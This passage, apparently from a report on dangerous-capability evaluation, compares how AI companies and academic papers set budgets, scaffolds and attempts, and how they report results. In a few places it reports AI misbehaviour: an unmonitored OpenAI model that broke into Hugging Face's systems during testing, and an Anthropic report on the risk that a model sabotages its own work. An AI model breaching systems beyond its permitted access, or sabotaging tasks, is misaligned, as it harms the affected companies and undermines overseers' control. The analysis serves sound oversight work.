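| Budget and attempts | No rule | The most capable settings, but no figures | "Appropriate" inference compute, but no figures |
| Tools and scaffolds | No rule | The best scaffolds available | Appropriate scaffolding |
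| Fine-tuning | No rule | If OpenAI will release the weights | Not named, but covers "other augmentations" |
| Realistic attackers | Some capability thresholds describe their skills and money | Tests approximate what the expected attacker could draw out | Tests allow for outsiders who put in more effort than Google |
| Later improvement | A new risk report every three to six months | Treats results as a lower bound and reassesses them as techniques improve | Sets early alert thresholds and tests again |

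OpenAI's rules are the most specific of the three. They require testing a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks, which removes one cause of misleading failures. They also treat offering users fine-tuning as a change that may require new tests. But "the most capable settings" could mean one attempt or a hundred. An evaluator could also choose the highest reasoning effort and still stop each run too early.

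Google's framework explicitly uses inability to justify accepting a model's risk. If a model reaches none of the capability levels that Google tracks, Google considers its risk acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous capability than Google puts into testing for it, and that its tests must therefore be conservative.

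When assessing whether a model can speed up AI research, Google may also judge it by how much it helps Google's own researchers, because the company does not expect anyone else to work much harder at using AI for this purpose. This is useful evidence because the researchers have large budgets and a strong reason to make the model work, but it covers only the ways of using the model that they have tried.

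Anthropic's original policy required it to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numerical rules with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version has no equivalent rule.

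Fixed numbers go out of date, but they let people see when a company has broken its own rule. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some other tests left out basic techniques, such as a chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. A requirement for "appropriate" effort would have made it harder to tell whether these gaps broke a rule.

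The thresholds can contain resource limits too. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, could use a model to develop a new biological weapon. Another is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model that could do all their work at 20 times the cost would not meet that condition, but it would be false to say it couldn't do the work.

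### Legal rules based on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter oversight if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that the amount of computation used in training is no longer a good predictor of what a model can do once people use it. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

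Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to oversight, which could take the form of technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set.
- They would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.
- They would keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, and show them to auditors on request.

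Testing at the largest available budget would prevent a developer from ruling out a capability at 100,000 tokens and then selling access to a million. It would not fully solve the problem, because an agent can call a model hundreds of times, with a separate reasoning budget for each call. A limit on each call also has little effect once a model's weights are public and people can run it on their own computers. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers of such models publish the information in a model card instead.

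Companies are already connecting their voluntary frameworks to the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's approach is still based on the *Preparedness Framework*, so the questions about budgets and attempts that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't settle also matter for OpenAI's legal compliance.

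### Three decisions about real models

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it concluded that neither reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But it also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest elicitation gap could change the decision.

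In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Its public notice doesn't give a token budget, a number of attempts, a scaffold or a safety margin, so a reader who wants to judge the claim has to look for them in the longer system card. Anthropic does say that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. For that reason, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. This was a sensible response to weak evidence of inability, because the report considers what would happen if the model were more capable than the tests suggested.

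On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework. This is a weaker statement than saying that Astra had reached that level, but OpenAI still acted on it, because carrying on as before would have required a successful argument that the model lacked Critical capabilities.

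After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that the model met the threshold. "With the right tools and access", it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This claim includes the conditions under which it holds. The same model could have scored low on a test without those tools, leaving OpenAI with little information about the danger.

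A developer can rely on an inability claim without writing a safety case, simply by deciding that a model is too weak to need monitoring. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

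OpenAI has since made stricter monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% extra computation. In August 2026, it also announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems.

### Do the reports support their conclusions?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, writing as ailabwatch, 2025) reviews reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main complaint is that the companies publish scores without explaining why those scores indicate safety or which scores would change their minds.

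On three of four biology tests, for example, OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts, and o3 did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain how these results were compatible with its conclusion. In cybersecurity, it said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level tasks, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access. The word "sufficiently" does not specify θ, the success rate that would refute the claim, so no score can prove the claim wrong.

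Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly, and gives these examples:

| Test | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, tested by Anthropic | 0.51, tested by METR |
| One set of cyber tasks, with a Meta model | 5%, tested by Meta | 100%, tested by other researchers |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 with one attempt | About 0.72 with several attempts |

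Anthropic had cautioned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman thinks the likely reason for the difference is worse elicitation but accepts that there may be a good explanation. Companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, so the examples are deliberately chosen bad cases. They show that large errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

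Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber capabilities. But Meta's tests gave no good reason to think so, and they might have missed those capabilities in a model that had them.

Anthropic claimed to have shown, using tests like RE-Bench, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objects to this claim. If METR could more than double an earlier model's score with a different setup, a low score from Anthropic's setup is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't do these tasks.

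Differences in how developers count attempts cause similar problems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one developer reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts for cyber tasks, but often reported the success rate on a single attempt for AI self-improvement tasks. For multiple-choice biology questions, it scored the most common of 32 answers. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the 12-attempt method gives 72% and the single-attempt method gives 10%. Scoring the most common answer may give zero, because an answer given 10% of the time is rarely the most common. Each method suits some purposes, but a reader who overlooks the difference might conclude that the model is much better at cyberattacks than at AI self-improvement.

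In his 2026 talk, Brown calls for replacing single scores with capability curves and for companies to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of compute. If a curve is still rising where the test ends, anyone arguing that the model lacks the capability has to add a margin for the part of the curve that evaluators did not measure.

Outsiders often can't tell what evaluators did, and reporting standards address this problem. STREAM is one such standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. The paper argues that publishing test results builds trust and lets other people examine the methods. A reporting standard can reveal that an evaluator allowed only one attempt, but someone still has to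 decide whether one attempt was enough to support the claim.

### The case for limited testing

Developers limit tokens, time and turns to keep tests affordable and make results comparable, as AISI points out. But these limits also rest on the assumption that a larger budget would make little difference.

Cost is a stronger objection for some tests than for others. AISI's cyber runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100, which is little for a leading developer. If each attempt cost $300, as it might on some benchmarks, the same 710 attempts would cost $213,000 for one model and one scaffold. Evaluators could spend less by running every task at a modest budget and using the large one only for tasks where the model was still making progress.

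Evaluators may have more trouble finding time than money. Anthropic's original policy required comprehensive tests every three months. According to Anthropic, one round finished three days late because the team was improving its elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. The longer interval is reasonable as long as models don't change much between tests. If progress is faster, the safety margin has to cover more improvement.

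OpenAI runs quick automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and can follow them with more thorough "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If no automated score reaches the level that OpenAI set in advance, its safety advisers may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A low token cap in the automated tests could therefore keep scores below that level and prevent the deep dives.

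Google sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before its capabilities become dangerous, and may test more often if progress is fast enough to make that margin inadequate. This approach assumes that there will be some warning sign before a capability becomes dangerous, which Barnett and Thiergart identify as a key premise of many safety cases.

Repeated testing works best when the developer can act on a bad result. A company that serves a model from its own computers can restrict or withdraw it if a new scaffold makes it dangerous, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues therefore think a safety case for an openly released model needs more foresight. It should also need a larger margin.

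### What outside evaluators can change

Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to want a reassuring result, but they often have less control over the setup, since their access determines what they can change.

| Access | What evaluators can usually change | What often stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Prompts and number of attempts | Scaffold, built-in tools and hidden instructions |
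| Programming interface | Also the scaffold, tools and budget, up to the provider's limits | Refusals, filters and some sampling settings |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also some training | Which data and training methods the provider allows |
| Downloaded weights | Nearly everything | Their own hardware, money and training data |

An evaluator who has only API access can try a hundred attempts and a new scaffold, but neither will help if the provider's filters block every biology question. Developers can test a version of the model without safety training, and some do. Evaluators may also be unable to read a commercial model's hidden reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether the model attempted the task and failed or did not attempt it.

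Outside evaluators can show that a model has a capability with one verified success, however limited their access was, but if they see only failures, they can't support a broad claim that the model lacks it unless they know their access was good enough.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports did not state the level and type of access that evaluators had, or their backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposes a standard card that covers these points along with the evaluation's scope and methods, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the evaluation.

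Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who read its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their comments. It requires a full review if a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a public or private review of any report or part of one. Reviewers can criticise a test for having too small a budget, but the policy gives them no right to rerun it with a larger one.

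In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot concerns the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it does not by itself let outsiders check whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. For that, they would also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it and enough computation to match a well-funded attacker.

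## What published research reports about the setups it tested

Many claims about what AI can't do come from academic papers, which doctors, teachers and officials may use to decide whether to rely on AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of these papers. They recorded which models researchers tested, how fully the papers described the setup, and whether the conclusions were about those models or about AI in general.

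### How the audit worked

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". From 112,303 candidate records, they kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

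A DeepSeek model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text where available (4,766 papers). Two people coded a sample as a check. They agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. The researchers' protocol required them to pause the audit when this happened, but they did not. They later replaced that judgement with a fixed rule that treats the strongest model a paper tested as its main one.

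To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks using item response theory. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, so each paper gets a gap:

gap = index of the best model publicly available at the time of the test − index of the strongest model tested

The audit looks at three ways a paper can fall short of showing what AI could do at the time. The researchers may have tested an older model, tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, or not described the setup.

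### Older and cheaper models

The median gap between the model a paper tested and the best available model was 10.45 points on the index. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap widened by an average of 4.07 points a year, though not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. In early 2026, the strongest model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

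For 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This median is sensitive to release dates, because 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, excludes that pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points. The difference can't be negative, because the researchers selected only papers for which a stronger model existed.

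The size of the main gap depends on assumptions too. Most papers don't give the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. For the many papers that name only "ChatGPT", without a version, they assumed the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
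| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model then available in ChatGPT | 2.21 |
| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |

The gap of 3.52 points does not rely on guesses about dates, but it comes from only 746 papers, whose authors may also have chosen their models more carefully. The 2.21 figure is probably too low, because when a paper's full text named the version of ChatGPT, that version was often older than the test date would suggest. There is strong evidence that the typical paper tested a model behind the best available, but much weaker evidence of how far behind it was.

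All these figures reflect the effect of model choice. The index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across the settings Epoch AI has on record, so any loss from a poor prompt or a small budget would add to the gap.

### Missing setups and claims about "AI"

Few papers describe their setup in enough detail for a reader to judge it. In one audit, only 21.2% of 524 full texts on models that can reason before answering stated whether reasoning was switched on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. Authors described their prompting strategy in 71.9% of the full texts where it applied, but stated whether the model had tools in only 5.6%. Only about 1% reported every part of the setup that the audit looked for.

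The date of the test appeared in 18.4% of full texts. Stricter journals may report the date more often. Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found it in 50.9% of 159 medical papers from leading journals.

Despite this, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a category. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A general conclusion may be justified if the researchers tested a wide range of strong models, but the audit counts such a paper the same way as one that tested a single weak model.

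Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that combined three problems: a model at least 12 points behind, a weak or poorly described setup, and a general conclusion without any comparison with people. In the four fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. Counting papers with either a general conclusion or no human comparison raised the figure to 36.8%.

Papers with negative conclusions had a gap 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This counts against blaming negative findings on old models, since outdated models are also a problem for papers with positive conclusions. A large gap does not make a conclusion false, because the best model might have failed the same test.

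### From one weak setup to a headline

Gringras and Salahshoor chose not to single out real papers for criticism. Instead, they describe an imaginary study that combines common faults:

1. In 2026, researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis, without worked examples, reasoning, tools or web search.
2. Their methods section omits the exact model version and the testing software.
3. Their abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".
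4. A newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".
5. Doctors, regulators and policy advisers repeat the claim.

A doctor who reads only the abstract would reasonably conclude that language models can't diagnose patients. The abstract has changed the claim's M, the model, from one small model to all language models and dropped the limits on S, the permitted setups. The headline then extends M to all of AI. The example shows how a claim could broaden this way, but not how often it happens, because the audit did not follow any real claim from paper to headline.

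To illustrate how much a weak setup might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified by nine factors, one for each downgrade, and get 9.9%. But four of the factors also involve a change of model. The scaffold factor, 0.53, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tools factor, 0.69, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Those four factors alone reduce 80.8% to about 23%, and the setup's share of that drop can't be separated from the model's in this calculation.

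Six of the nine factors are also estimates based on other published comparisons, and multiplying them assumes the downgrades don't affect one another. Gringras and Salahshoor offer the calculation only as an illustration. Experiments that keep the model fixed are much better evidence. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software preserved its reasoning and summarised old context.

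### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a list of 13 items that authors should report. Like the Evaluation Card and the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, it covers choices that readers would otherwise have to guess. The table shows the main items filled in for the imaginary study, with invented details where the example gives none.

| Item | Entry for the imaginary study |
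|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version (core) | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 |
| 3. Test dates | 12–23 January 2026 |
| 4. Tier and reason for choosing it | Cheaper relative of GPT-4o, chosen for cost |
| 5. Type of capability claimed (core) | What this low-cost model can do, not what the best models can do |
| 7. Reasoning mode (core) | Not applicable, because the model has none |
| 9. Tools and retrieval | None, and no web search |
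| 10. Scaffold | None |
| 11. Prompting strategy | Instructions only, without worked examples |
| 12. Sampling and number of runs | Temperature 0, one run per case |
| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | The conclusion names GPT-4o mini and the missing tools |

The abstract could then say, "GPT-4o mini failed at clinical diagnosis when tested without worked examples, tools or web search." A newspaper would find it harder to turn that sentence into a claim about all AI.

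Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject papers that omit any of the three core items, which would take about two sentences to report. The test date is not one of the three, although the audit had to guess most test dates because they were not reported. A separate specification for the checklist instead bases rejection on the model version and the test date, and the two rules have not been reconciled.

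None of the 13 titles mentions a total token budget or a limit on the length of answers, though one covers the reasoning budget. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science, has items for the maximum number of tokens, the number of runs and the exact prompts. Even a complete checklist would not show whether a better setup would have changed the result, because that requires testing the better setup.

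Better reporting can't make publication faster. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes how findings can be partly outdated by the time they have been written up, peer-reviewed and published. But it also quotes Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, who argues that peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Older findings can stay useful if readers know which model they concern, especially if people still use it. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to newer models, though they did not measure how much of the gap is due to cost.

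### Same label, different difficulty

Two papers can also disagree because one used a harder test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that differences in test difficulty explain much of the dispute over whether language models can reason (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, *Nature*, 2026).

In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual a question is. Ratings run from 0 to 5 or above, and on a sample they agreed well with a consensus of five people. The team then tested 15 models and defined each model's ability on a scale as the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, provided that no other scale makes the question harder. According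 to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, these ability profiles predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

As in item response theory, the success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as questions get harder. For example, a model with an ability of 3.2 might solve about 95% of questions at level 2, 62% at level 3 and 13% at level 4. Researchers could argue that this model can or can't reason, depending on whether they used the easiest or the hardest questions.

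A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K needs little reasoning, while the easy half of OlymMATH mostly needs reasoning at around level 3 and the hard half has many more questions at level 4. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides of the dispute are partly right.

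That summary also says that AI can reason "only to a point", which is a claim about AI in general. The 15 models tested included GPT-4o and o1, so the level at which they failed is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

Difficulty and resources are hard to separate because harder tasks often need both more ability and more computation. One of the 18 scales, called volume, is based on how long a competent person would need for a task. A test can score high on volume by combining ten easy sums and requiring all ten answers to be right. Long tasks also tend to use more tokens, so a high-volume question is more likely to hit a token cap.

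The best way to separate the two explanations is to run both tests with both setups, using the same model. Suppose one paper reports 90% on test A with a large budget and code execution, and another reports 15% on test B with a small budget and no tools. The two explanations predict different results for the combinations that neither paper tried:

| Test and setup | If difficulty explains the conflict | If resources explain it |
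|---|---|---|
| A, generous setup (published) | 90% | 90% |
| B, restricted setup (published) | 15% | 15% |
| A, restricted setup (new) | 88% | 17% |
| B, generous setup (new) | 18% | 87% |

Evidence suggests that both effects are real. The two OlymMATH scores come from one paper, so differences between research teams' setups are unlikely to explain the gap between them, though a shared token cap could still have lowered the score more on the harder half. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score at the highest reasoning effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when ARC Prize changed the setup but kept the same games.

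Zhou and colleagues found higher reasoning scores in models that write long chains of thought, but those models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of extra computation. A further test could measure one model's ability profile at several token budgets. If its reasoning score rose from 3.2 to 4.2 with a larger budget, the score would reflect both the model and its budget. If the score stayed at 3.2, that would be evidence that the obstacle was difficulty rather than the budget.
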